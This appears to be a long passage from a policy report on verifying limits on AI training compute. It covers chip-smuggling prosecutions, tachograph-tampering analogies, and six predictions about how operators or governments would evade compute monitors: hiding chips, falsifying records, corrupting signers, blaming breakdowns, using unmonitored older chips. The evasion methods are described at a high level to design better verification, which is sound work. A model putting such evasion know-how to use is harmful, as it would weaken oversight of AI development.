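In March 2026, the American government announced that a scheme to smuggle chips through Thailand had been thwarted. Bloomberg counted it as the government's fifth chip-diversion case since the previous August. Constantin reports that in early October prosecutors charged a California man with sending $300 million of AI servers to China. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan has indicted nine people over the illegal export of Nvidia's B300, one of the company's more recent chips. In July 2026, Taiwanese authorities also detained four Supermicro employees for questioning over sales to a technology company.

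These cases can't show how much smuggling there is, any more than tachograph convictions could show how many drivers cheated.

The Next Web cites a Financial Times investigation that estimated that roughly $1 billion of advanced AI processors reached China in the three months after a major tightening of the controls, or about 20,000 chips at the same assumed price. If the American prosecutors are right, a single buyer accounted for half that sum in about three weeks of 2025. A billion dollars a quarter therefore looks more like a minimum than a central estimate, at least for the busiest part of that year. The true figure could be several times higher, and the prosecutions do little to narrow the range.

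### What Nvidia's chief executive told the Senate

For years Nvidia maintained that smugglers were not getting its most advanced chips into China. After the Supermicro-linked arrests in March 2026, a spokesperson called the enforcement mechanisms "rigorous and effective" (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs*).

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that, regretfully, he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling. Huang had a commercial reason to keep denying the problem, which makes the admission more credible, but it doesn't show how many chips were smuggled. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the export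 rules and could not control how its chips moved through the supply chain.

Senators also asked Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer under American investigation for possible smuggling. Huang said he had learned of the investigation in 2024. Nvidia later inspected Megaspeed's data centres. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let Nvidia examine some of the equipment. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang testified that he believed it had not diverted chips to China.

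In this case, reluctance to be inspected was useful evidence, and the supplier acted on it. The Supermicro-linked case shows that willingness to be inspected doesn't reliably show compliance. Company-1 let the auditors in, but prosecutors say it had prepared replicas for them.

Huang offered Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's location software, as part of the remedy. It addresses whether a chip is still where its buyer said it would be, a question the auditors failed to answer.

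### Where chips are and what they do

Export controls concern who has a chip and where it is. Verifying a training run means finding out how much computing a chip did, and for which model. Someone can break one kind of rule while complying with the other, for example by using a smuggled chip only for weather forecasts, or by using chips in a declared data centre to train a model far above an agreed limit.

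In his opening statement, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, complained that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). A location check would not detect this because the chips don't move. Remote use was generally legal when Bloomberg described it in May 2026, but since November, data centres abroad have needed an American licence to supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies.

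Smuggling matters to training verification mainly because it shows how chip inventories can be wrong. Inspectors who want to know how much computing a country or company has done need a list of its chips, and they would naturally start from sales records. In the Supermicro-linked case, those records would allegedly have listed thousands of chips in Southeast Asia after they had gone to China, where they would be undeclared compute.

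Chips that disappear from a register are easier to discover than chips that were never on it. Suppose a register lists 500,000 chips and 10,000 (2%) are missing. If inspectors ask to see 150 randomly chosen chips from the register, they have a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. But this works only if they can tell a genuine chip from a replica, and the auditors in August 2025 allegedly did not. Inspectors in the receiving country couldn't find the smuggled chips by sampling their own register, because the chips aren't listed there.

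The case also gives a rough idea of how long it can take to act on a suspicion. About ten months passed between Supermicro's first audit of Company-1 and the Commerce Department's request for a hold, which is about as long as the large training run in the earlier example would take. A developer who needs to finish only one run might accept being found out afterwards. The comparison is loose, since a smuggler is most exposed when the goods move, while a training run draws power for months and gives inspectors longer to notice it.

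The smuggling cases provide much less evidence about the monitors proposed for training. None of the prosecutions described here involved a false operation count or a forged training transcript, because the smugglers faced no such monitor. The absence of these forgeries is therefore not evidence that the monitors would be secure. Similarly, the lack of forged driver cards in the 1990s, before the cards were in use, did not show that they were impossible to forge.

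More direct evidence comes from laboratories, where academic researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated attestation on current commercial hardware. Chipmakers including Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to withstand such physical attacks. That may be reasonable for a cloud customer who trusts the data centre's guards but not its software. Under a limit on AI training, however, the guards would work for the operator being inspected, so inspectors could not rely solely on attestation from today's chips.

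## What does the transport record predict about evasion of AI compute monitoring?

Anyone who wanted to evade a limit on AI training would probably hide chips or falsify paperwork before trying to defeat a monitor. This is the first of six predictions that the transport record supports, and it has the strongest evidence. The other five are about what cheats would do if they couldn't avoid the monitor, and which of regulators' decisions would make cheating easier. Nobody has tested any of the six on AI training, because no regulator yet measures training compute independently.

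### 1. Most evasion will go around the monitor

About 70% of the British tachograph convictions involved no tampering, and chip smugglers have so far relied on false papers and replica servers. In AI training, the equivalents would be using undeclared compute and falsifying records of who owns the chips, where they are and what they did.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without using transport evidence. It splits the verification of an AI agreement into three jobs: preventing violations at monitored sites, making sure new chips go only to those sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. It sorts the measures in eight published proposals by job and finds that most attention went to the monitored sites. The paper says that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show".

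Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate how many chips could be hidden. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. At the speed in the earlier example, a million chips could do 10^26 operations in about three days. That is an upper limit, because most of these chips probably belong to ordinary businesses and sit in many different buildings.

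Smuggled chips are a more definite source of undeclared compute. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The estimate is very uncertain because it extrapolates from just over ten schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. Smuggling also happens outside China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

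The main objection is that a large training run needs a large building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can usually find a site with the equivalent of 10,000 H100s (about 10 megawatts) if nobody has tried to hide it. They rely on a single test, in which software examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones in the sample. They can't rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

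That would be enough to enforce a high threshold but not a low one. One of the eight proposals would monitor any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, and even a hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that earlier researchers had not seriously investigated whether outsiders could detect a data centre under the sea. It's unclear whether anyone could build one large enough to train a leading model.

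Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore propose tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. This is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. But tracking depends on sales records, registers and customs papers, which smugglers already falsify. It would make undeclared compute scarcer but give cheats more reason to falsify records, which is another way of bypassing the monitor.

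This prediction deserves high confidence, at least until inspectors have a reliable register of existing chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), a catalogue of 28 verification mechanisms, also puts secret projects in a separate category from the monitoring of declared chips.

### 2. Cheats will exploit what secure readings leave out

After the EU encrypted the signal between a lorry's motion sensor and its vehicle unit, cheats gave the sensor a false motion to measure. Someone might similarly make a chip's counter miss some operations. But a closer parallel is the cold-chain log that accurately records cold air around fish that was already too warm, because a count of operations can also be accurate without showing whether they trained a prohibited model, answered customers' questions or forecast the weather.

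Supporters and critics of location checks agree that they don't show how a chip is used. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, presents this as a privacy safeguard, saying the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* treats it as a defect, because a chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

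So inspectors also have to check the operator's description of the work, and the methods for doing this are immature. One open problem, according to Baker, Kulp and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), is how to detect code and data designed to fool inspectors who re-run part of a job. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify a chip's work from outside measurements such as power use if a government were trying to mislead the inspectors. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then match the measurements to jobs they had identified. Ansari warns that training a model and running a finished one may come to look more alike.

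However, inspectors may not need to know the purpose of every operation. In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of its jobs, inspectors verify as many as they can, and the operator has to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a prohibited training run.

Suppose inspectors verify 95% of a year's work at a site with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations per second. The remaining 5% comes to about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. At a site with 100,000 chips, the remaining 5% would be about 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. Inspectors would have to verify more than 99% of the work there to bring the remainder below it. Compute accounting therefore works well at smaller sites but demands much more of inspectors at the largest ones. It also depends on inspectors knowing about every site.

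Another approach is to limit what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The outside links would be fast enough for a finished model to send its answers but too slow for the groups to train a large model together efficiently. Inspectors would then have less need to know what each chip was doing. Training methods that need less communication between groups would weaken this safeguard.

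A count of operations certainly doesn't reveal their purpose. It seems right to be only moderately confident that cheats would exploit this, because they would need a false description that holds up when inspectors re-run part of the work, and hiding chips may be easier.

### 3. People with trusted access will be the weak point

Fitters took bribes to falsely seal and calibrate tachographs, and some American log providers allegedly rewrote their customers' records. *Monitoring and Metering* describes similar problems with two other kinds of monitor.

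The first is the prepaid electricity meter used in South Africa. Customers buy a code from a vending machine and enter it into their meter. In early systems, each machine held the keys for a whole neighbourhood's meters. Criminals stole some of the machines and sold codes themselves. To stop them, the electricity company generally had to change the keys in every local meter. The remedy was to put a credit balance in each machine's security chip. The balance fell with each sale, and the company topped it up only after the takings reached the bank, so a stolen machine would soon stop working.

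The second is the electronic ankle tag that British courts use to enforce curfews. In this case the companies that ran the monitors cheated, rather than the people who wore them. In 2013 it emerged that the two main contractors, Serco and G4S, had been charging the government since 2005 for tags on people who had been acquitted or who were in prison, abroad or dead.

For AI compute, the trusted people would include engineers who sign chip firmware, technicians who replace monitors or calibrate power meters, clerks who keep the chip register, and auditors who certify sites. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for monitoring built into chips. Somebody who can sign firmware could make every chip of a given type send false reports.

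But far fewer of these people would need watching. Europe's tachographs depend on a large network of workshops that need hauliers' business, whereas a handful of companies sign the firmware for nearly all advanced AI chips. Tachographs also have to be adjusted for tyre size, and a counter of chip operations needs no such adjustment. Regulators could require several organisations to sign a firmware update before it takes effect. They could also copy the South African remedy by letting a signing key approve only a fixed number of chips before somebody else has to renew it.

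Researchers are also trying to rely less on secret keys. Because somebody with physical access to a chip could extract the key that identifies it, Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Whoever keeps the list of fingerprints would also need to be monitored.

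Staff can expose cheating as well as help with it. Three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. The chance that at least one of *n* people reports a violation is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

where *q* is the chance that any one of them does. If *q* is 2%, a scheme known to a single technician has a 2% chance of exposure, one known to 50 people has a 64% chance, and one known to 200 has a 98% chance. The formula assumes that people decide independently, which is unlikely if they all fear the same employer or the same police. But it suggests that corruption is a greater danger where one person's access is enough, such as signing firmware or certifying an audit, than where a whole data centre would have to keep quiet.

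We can be fairly confident in this prediction for companies, but less so for governments, because a government that orders the cheating itself has less need to bribe anyone.

### 4. Breakdowns will serve as excuses

A driver who destroys a driver card on purpose can blame static electricity. An operator of AI chips could likewise blame a fault if a monitor stopped reporting or its keys disappeared.

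The difficulty for inspectors is that genuine faults would greatly outnumber tampering. Suppose a country has 100,000 monitors, 1% of them fail innocently each year, and operators tamper with ten. If every failure and every case of tampering raises an alarm, inspectors get about 1,010 alarms, of which ten are real:

10 / (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

A more sensitive monitor wouldn't help, because the one in this example already catches every case of tampering. Inspectors need a way to separate the ten from the thousand, and a cross-check can provide one. For example, they could check whether the electricity company's figures for the site fit the work the operator says its chips were doing.

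Suppose the cross-check raises doubts about 90% of the monitors that somebody tampered with, but only 5% of those that simply broke. It leaves inspectors with nine real cases and 50 false ones. A second cross-check that is equally good, and independent of the first, would leave about eight real cases and two or three false ones:

| | Tampering | Innocent faults | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
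| Monitor alone | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| With one cross-check | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| With two independent cross-checks | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |

The tradeoff is that inspectors miss two of the ten real cases. The improvement also depends on the cross-checks being independent. If a power cut breaks the monitor and also disturbs the electricity figures, an innocent operator will look suspicious. The 90% and 5% are invented, and without measured error rates nobody can say how much a real cross-check would help.

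Inspectors could also compare sites. If the 100,000 monitors are spread evenly over 100 sites, each site should have about ten innocent failures a year, give or take three. If all ten cases of tampering were at one site, that site would have about 20 failures. An honest site would have 20 or more by chance about once in 300 years, so if inspectors visited every site with at least 20 failures, about 60% of those visits would be to the site that cheated. But inspectors would learn nothing from the comparison if the ten cases were at ten different sites.

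*Monitoring and Metering* describes how noisy such comparisons can be. Electricity companies look for theft by comparing the reading on a meter shared by about 30 houses with the amount of prepaid electricity those houses have bought. The two figures often differ even without theft because customers hoard their prepayment codes and meter readers lie about when they took the reading. The companies therefore treat a discrepancy as a lead for investigators, not as proof of theft.

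Tavenner's interview with Jacob Feldgoise, a co-author of a Georgetown University study of chip tracking, suggests the same division of work. The study simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signals from trusted servers did. Feldgoise and his colleagues would use the signals mainly to find leads, then send inspectors to follow them up.

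If regulators treat every broken monitor as evidence of tampering, they risk punishing innocent people. In Britain, satellite tags on men under anti-terrorism orders tended to break off after about six months, and the authorities prosecuted the wearers for tampering and imprisoned them. Three were acquitted after the government refused to let outside experts examine the evidence. In a later case, a court had tags fitted to Ross Anderson, who wrote *Monitoring and Metering*, and two other researchers. Two of the three tags broke, one when it caught on a radiator and the other after a game of football. The strap's fixing was made of a plastic that cracks under repeated stress. Before penalising anyone for a failed monitor, regulators need to know how often monitors fail without tampering.

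A large training run also needs thousands of chips. If each monitor covers one chip, ten tampered monitors would conceal at most about 1.3 × 10^23 operations in a year, roughly 1% of the EU's threshold. To hide a large run, an operator would need so many monitors to fail that inspectors would notice. This objection is weaker if one monitor covers a whole rack or building.

Repair deadlines would make the excuse even less valuable. If the 1,000 monitors that fail in an ordinary year stayed broken for a year each, their chips could do about 1.3 × 10^25 operations unobserved, just over the EU's threshold. If operators had to repair each monitor within 15 days, the time a driver may work without a tachograph card, the total would be about 5 × 10^23. A stricter rule would keep a chip switched off until its monitor worked again, so the operator would lose money from any breakdown, whatever the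 cause.

Baker and colleagues point to nuclear agreements as a precedent for dealing with operators who refuse inspections altogether. Under those agreements, inspectors can presume that a country that won't cooperate has something to hide. An AI agreement could also make the refusal a violation in itself, so nobody would have to prove what the operator was hiding.

Operators will almost certainly blame some tampering on faults. We should be much less confident that this excuse could hide a large training run, provided regulators track failure rates and set short repair deadlines.

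### 5. Older chips will leave a way out for years

Europe took 14 years to switch to digital tachographs, and lorries that never leave their own country can still have older devices. If governments required monitors in new AI chips, the millions of chips already in use would similarly lack them.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that older chips will run for years "with limited or no guarantees" after designs such as the FlexHEG appear. Koopmanschap and Barten are optimistic about monitoring declared sites, but partly because they leave out older and general-purpose chips that have no built-in security. They say monitors outside the chip might cover those chips, but call it an open question whether these would work in every case.

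The Chip Security Act might create a gap of this kind. The version that Rehman quotes covers chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. A chip that reached a foreign data centre before the requirement took effect, and stayed there, would apparently not need a security mechanism.

Chips don't last as long as lorries, and computing capacity is growing fast, so the gap might close sooner. If the world's AI computing capacity doubled every year after governments began requiring monitors, the older chips would provide an eighth of the total after three years and about 3% after five, even if none wore out.

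But that share is a misleading measure of the danger, because ten thousand older chips could still pass 10^25 operations in about a month, however many newer chips there were elsewhere. As training becomes more efficient, an old chip can become more useful for building a prohibited model. The gap closes only when enough of the old chips are scrapped or monitored.

Retrofitting existing chips could close the gap faster. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version of the FlexHEG in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no working prototype. Baker and colleagues expect that some network taps and power sensors could also work with existing chips, although the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware around the chip. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could immediately start counting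 the older chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave the building. Inspectors would then know where the chips were, but not what they were being used for.

There will very likely be a long period when older and newer generations of chips are both in use. Only moderate confidence that cheats would make much use of it seems justified, because nobody has measured how often hauliers chose older lorries in order to cheat, and somebody with undeclared chips has no need to worry about which generation they are.

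### 6. Combining purposes will multiply the motives to cheat

A lorry's speed limiter takes its signal from the tachograph, so a driver who only wants to go faster has a reason to interfere with the record of working hours. *Monitoring and Metering* gives smart electricity meters as another example of adding a function to a monitor. Many let the supplier cut off a customer remotely, which helps with unpaid bills. But this creates a much stronger reason to attack the meters, because a hostile country that gained control of the switches could turn off the power in millions of homes. Britain hurriedly added protections in the mid-2010s, after the project was well under way.

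An AI monitor could combine even more functions, such as counting operations, reporting its location, enforcing a licence and shutting down the chip. A government that would accept an operation counter might work hard to defeat a device that a rival could use to shut down its AI industry.

A simple calculation shows how motives can add up. Suppose 5% of operators want to falsify the count, 10% want to hide the location and 10% want to disable the remote switch. If these wishes are independent, the share with at least one reason to defeat a combined device is

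1 − (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 23%

An operator who defeats the combined device for any of these reasons may also corrupt the count. With separate devices, only the 5% would have a reason to interfere with the counter. The same operators probably resent all three functions, so the true figure for the combined device would be lower than 23%, but at least 10%.

A shutoff switch can also give honest operators a motive to evade monitoring. Ansari describes proposals for chips that stop working if nobody can verify their location. If the location check mistakenly failed for 1% of 100,000 chips each year, 1,000 chips would shut down, and their owners would want a way around the check.

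The mere suspicion that chip tracking has a second purpose has already caused political trouble. In summer 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American location-tracking efforts and other alleged security risks in the company's H20 chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025). Nvidia responded that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that locating a chip by timing its replies requires neither, but Nvidia still feared that foreign customers would distrust its chips.

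Supporters of the Chip Security Act have tried to keep its purpose narrow. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip, such as a kill switch or a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area). A manufacturer could apparently still add one voluntarily.

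Still, there are serious arguments for combining functions in one device. Separate devices cost more, and each adds more false alarms and more seals to check. Designers can also protect one sealed enclosure more thoroughly than several. And a device that can stop a prohibited training run may be worth having even if it attracts more tampering, since an inspector who only receives a warning might take months to act on it. Baker and colleagues don't rule out monitors that can also enforce rules, but they urge caution and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

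An extra purpose can even make a monitor's readings more reliable if the operator values that purpose. Many hauliers wanted accurate tachographs to catch fuel thieves, and a data-centre operator might likewise take care of a monitor that warned of overheating and faulty chips. The prediction should therefore apply only to purposes that the operator dislikes, and a remote switch is the clearest example.

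Even in this narrower form, the claim deserves only low to moderate confidence. The argument is sensible, but nobody has measured how much tachograph tampering the speed limiter caused. We also can't tell from the lorry evidence whether using separate devices would have reduced total tampering or only spread the same amount across two devices.

### What would prove the predictions wrong?

Each prediction could turn out to be wrong in a way that inspectors could observe:

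| Prediction | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Evasion goes around the monitor | Over several years, inspectors trace more hidden computing to tampered monitors than to undeclared chips and false records |
| Cheats exploit what readings leave out | Inspectors re-run a random sample of declared jobs and find almost none misdescribed, but keep catching attacks on the links and keys |
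| Trusted people are the weak point | Most proven cases involve nobody with repair, calibration, auditing or signing rights |
| Breakdowns serve as excuses | Before they were caught, operators who cheated reported no more breakdowns than honest operators with the same equipment |
| Older chips leave a way out | Random checks find as much unexplained work on new chips as on old ones |
| Combined purposes multiply motives | Random checks find the same rate of tampering on combined and single-purpose devices at similar operators |

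Several of these tests depend on random checks because, as with lorries, targeted ones can't show how common cheating is.

We can also test the prediction about older chips without inspectors, by comparing prices. If people wanted older chips in order to avoid monitoring, second-hand chips without monitors should sell for more than monitored chips of the same speed. A premium could have innocent causes, such as worries about trade secrets, but the lack of a premium would imply that few buyers were trying to avoid monitoring.

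The first prediction is the hardest to refute, because inspectors who find no undeclared compute can't tell whether none exists or they missed it. They could test their search on declared sites, without telling the search team where those sites are. If the team found 45 of 50 but no undeclared sites, that would be fairly good evidence that there were few undeclared sites of that size, although a site would be harder to find if its owner were hiding it. If the team found only five of the 50, finding no undeclared sites would be very little evidence that few existed.

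## Does the comparison hold when sites are few and the evader may be a government?

The comparison holds fairly well for a company trying to avoid a domestic rule, and such a company should be easier to police than a haulier. It is much weaker for a government evading a treaty. Inspectors caught hauliers mainly by checking their records against evidence held by others, and a government can control most such evidence inside its own borders.

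### Fewer places to watch

About six million vehicles in the EU had tachographs in 2010. By Epoch AI's count, there are about 20.2 million advanced AI chips, but they stay in one place and large training runs use thousands of them together. If they were all housed in sites of 100,000 chips, there would be about 200 sites. Twenty resident inspectors at each would total 4,000 people, compared with the 60,040 officers who took part in the EU's road transport checks in 2021–22. The chips are actually more scattered, so this only indicates the scale.

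A large site is also hard to hide. At about a kilowatt per chip, 100,000 chips draw 100 megawatts, and the owner has to build a facility, connect it to the grid and remove the heat. A driver can decide to break the hours limit halfway through a journey, but a developer who wants to break a high compute limit usually has to start preparing long before, in ways that outsiders can see.

Chip production is concentrated too. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by a group of independent scientists, estimates that TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. The brief also describes a reporting system that would rely on the small number of companies that own large amounts of compute. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the chips would check that notice before granting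 access. This system would not cover a developer that owns its chips, and the brief warns that developers can evade some kinds of check by renting capacity in another country.

A data centre also has room for something a lorry cab does not, which is an inspector who stays.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The nearest existing arrangement began in October 2026, when the AI company Anthropic took in six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes their access as "employee-like". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that the company cannot veto their reports, but it can require them to omit certain sensitive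 information.

The right to redact matters a great deal in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions and say that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026) replied for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not supply the unredacted report and accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

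OpenAI followed in November with narrower arrangements. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for two of them are public in some detail, through Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and statements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

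| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Limited to an agreed scope | Selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Limits on publication | Anthropic can redact some sensitive information | OpenAI can request redactions; what staff say in conversation needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

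Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the OpenAI pilots but argued that they fell short of a September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match employee-level access. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. The terms are still better than some earlier ones. In a June 2026 post about an OpenAI model, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post before publication. Under the new terms, Transluce and Apollo can at least say publicly how restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce's full findings go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

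These arrangements are only a partial precedent for inspecting compute. The published assessments and plans cover how models behave and how fast research is progressing, and none is meant to check how many operations a training run used. The companies also volunteered, and OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who come in. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, however, which avoids one problem with tachograph workshops that depend on hauliers' fees.

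Secrecy is the larger obstacle. Anthropic gives "compute or training information" as its example of commercially sensitive material it can't publish, and a compute agreement would be about exactly that information. Inspectors working for a domestic regulator could see it under a legal duty of confidentiality and report only whether the company complied. A rival government would have to take the inspectors' word, and Anthropic has already refused the evidence to a parliamentary committee in a friendly country. A treaty could oblige companies to hand over more than they give voluntarily, but the rival would then receive the secrets the companies most want to keep from it.

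### When the evader is a government

The examiner in the Wisbech case relied on fuel receipts, delivery notes and a port's photographs. If the British government had been running the lorries, it might have had the photographs suppressed. A government evading an AI treaty could supply consistent false figures from the electricity company, the customs service and the chip register. Inspectors would then learn little from the cross-checks that are most useful against a company, and would need evidence from outside the country, such as satellite images, foreign chipmakers' sales records and other governments' intelligence.

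*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that the party under inspection is a government working with all the companies in its country. Cankaya points out that such a party could secretly test an attack on its own copy of the monitoring equipment and use it only once it worked reliably. A haulier could do something similar with one tachograph, but a government has the resources to do it for every layer of the system.

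Researchers disagree widely about whether hardware can withstand tampering by a government. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports expert estimates that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to "total impossibility". Baker and colleagues, who are among the more hopeful, found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that evaders could circumvent the monitors on and around chips until researchers make substantial progress. They consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the methods closest to ready, because these need no new technology.

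Those methods also work less well when the employer is a state. In the earlier example, each person who knew of a violation had a 2% chance of reporting it, and a scheme known to 200 people had a 98% chance of exposure. If a government picks loyal staff and imprisons informers, each person's chance of reporting might be only 0.1%, and the chance of exposure would fall to 18%. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from a hostile state, but consider the effectiveness of such programmes unclear.

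A government's claims of secrecy are also harder to dismiss than a haulier's. A record of driving hours contains little that would help a competitor, so a refusal to produce it was suspicious. A data centre may hold military systems, and Cankaya assumes that the inspecting government will try to steal whatever it can. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that even a site's location or computing capacity could reveal other strategic information. Honest and dishonest governments would therefore both ask inspectors to stay out of certain rooms.

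Cankaya proposes keeping the evidence in the building. Monitors on the network cables would record the work the chips do, and the inspecting side would receive only hashes, or fingerprints, of the records. It could then demand that the operator enter a random selection of the records into a sealed computer on the site, which would release only an answer in an agreed form. The design is meant to use existing components and to need no chip that both sides trust, but it does need guards, cameras and continuous control over who enters. Cankaya published it as a working draft to attract criticism, and it has not yet faced a serious attack.

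### Smaller sites, other chips and better algorithms

The advantages of scale may also shrink. Scher and Thiergart expect that sites with about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. Each would draw about 5 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which software found data centres in the one satellite-image test described earlier. INTELLECT-1, Ansari's example, was trained across several sites that exchanged results only once every 38 minutes, which made their traffic harder to recognise as training. Ansari thinks that within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest runs, but doesn't go as far as the most sceptical view in the review, that AI training is ordinary distributed computing and nobody could control it without controlling all such computing.

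Dividing a training run between sites also gives a cheat more sites to hide. Suppose informers, power records or intelligence have a 20% chance of exposing any one hidden site during the run. With two sites, the chance of exposing at least one is 36%. With 20 sites, enough for 100,000 chips, it is 99%. These figures assume the sites are exposed independently, so a single government that hides all of them equally well would face a lower risk. It's still unclear whether dispersed chips can train the most capable models.

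Chips made outside the agreement would be a more lasting problem, because the sales records of TSMC and its customers would never list them. If factories in a country that stayed out made 1% as many chips as exist today, that would be about 200,000 chips. If they were as fast as those in the earlier examples, together they could do 10^26 operations in two weeks. There is no consensus on how soon a country might make that many. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study that found very strict export controls can speed this up by giving the excluded country more reason to develop its own chips.

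Better algorithms have a similar effect without any new chips. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that takes 10,000 chips 289 days to train today would take the same chips 36 days in three years. Tachograph rules have never had this problem, because nine hours of driving tires a driver about as much now as it did in 1998.

### How much cheating can an agreement tolerate?

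Transport rules can be worth having even if many people break them. The harm from tired driving is spread over a huge number of journeys, each adding a small risk, so halving the number of illegal journeys should remove roughly half the harm. Anderson thought that 5–10% of British drivers offended persistently, but the other drivers' compliance was still valuable, so a transport ministry can reasonably aim for good compliance on average.

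An AI agreement might not be able to tolerate even one violator. If it is meant to stop anyone from training a particular kind of dangerous model, and 99 of 100 data centres comply, the remaining one can still train such a model. The harm from that model doesn't depend on how many others its owner decided not to train.

How far this applies depends on the agreement's purpose. If governments want to slow AI development generally, one run slightly above the limit may do little damage, and a country would probably need many experiments, as well as the final run, to gain a real lead. How good the monitoring has to be depends on how many covert runs would defeat a slowdown, and at what scale, a question Cankaya raises but leaves to readers.

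Deterrence may also be harder when the evader is a government. Under the earlier condition, cheating is worthwhile when *G > p × F*, where *G* is the gain, *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty. A haulier can lose its operator's licence, which could make *F* much larger than the gain from any one false record. A government may expect to gain more from a prohibited model than it would lose in sanctions. In that case, even certain detection (*p* = 1) wouldn't deter it, and other governments would have to find a larger penalty or act early enough to take away the gain.

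### Is timely detection enough?

Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect cheating early enough to act on it, and this idea is the best reply to the claim that one undetected run would ruin an AI agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) aim to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material, which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. For plutonium that is nearly ready to use, they aim to detect it within about a month, so that other governments have time to respond before there is a weapon.

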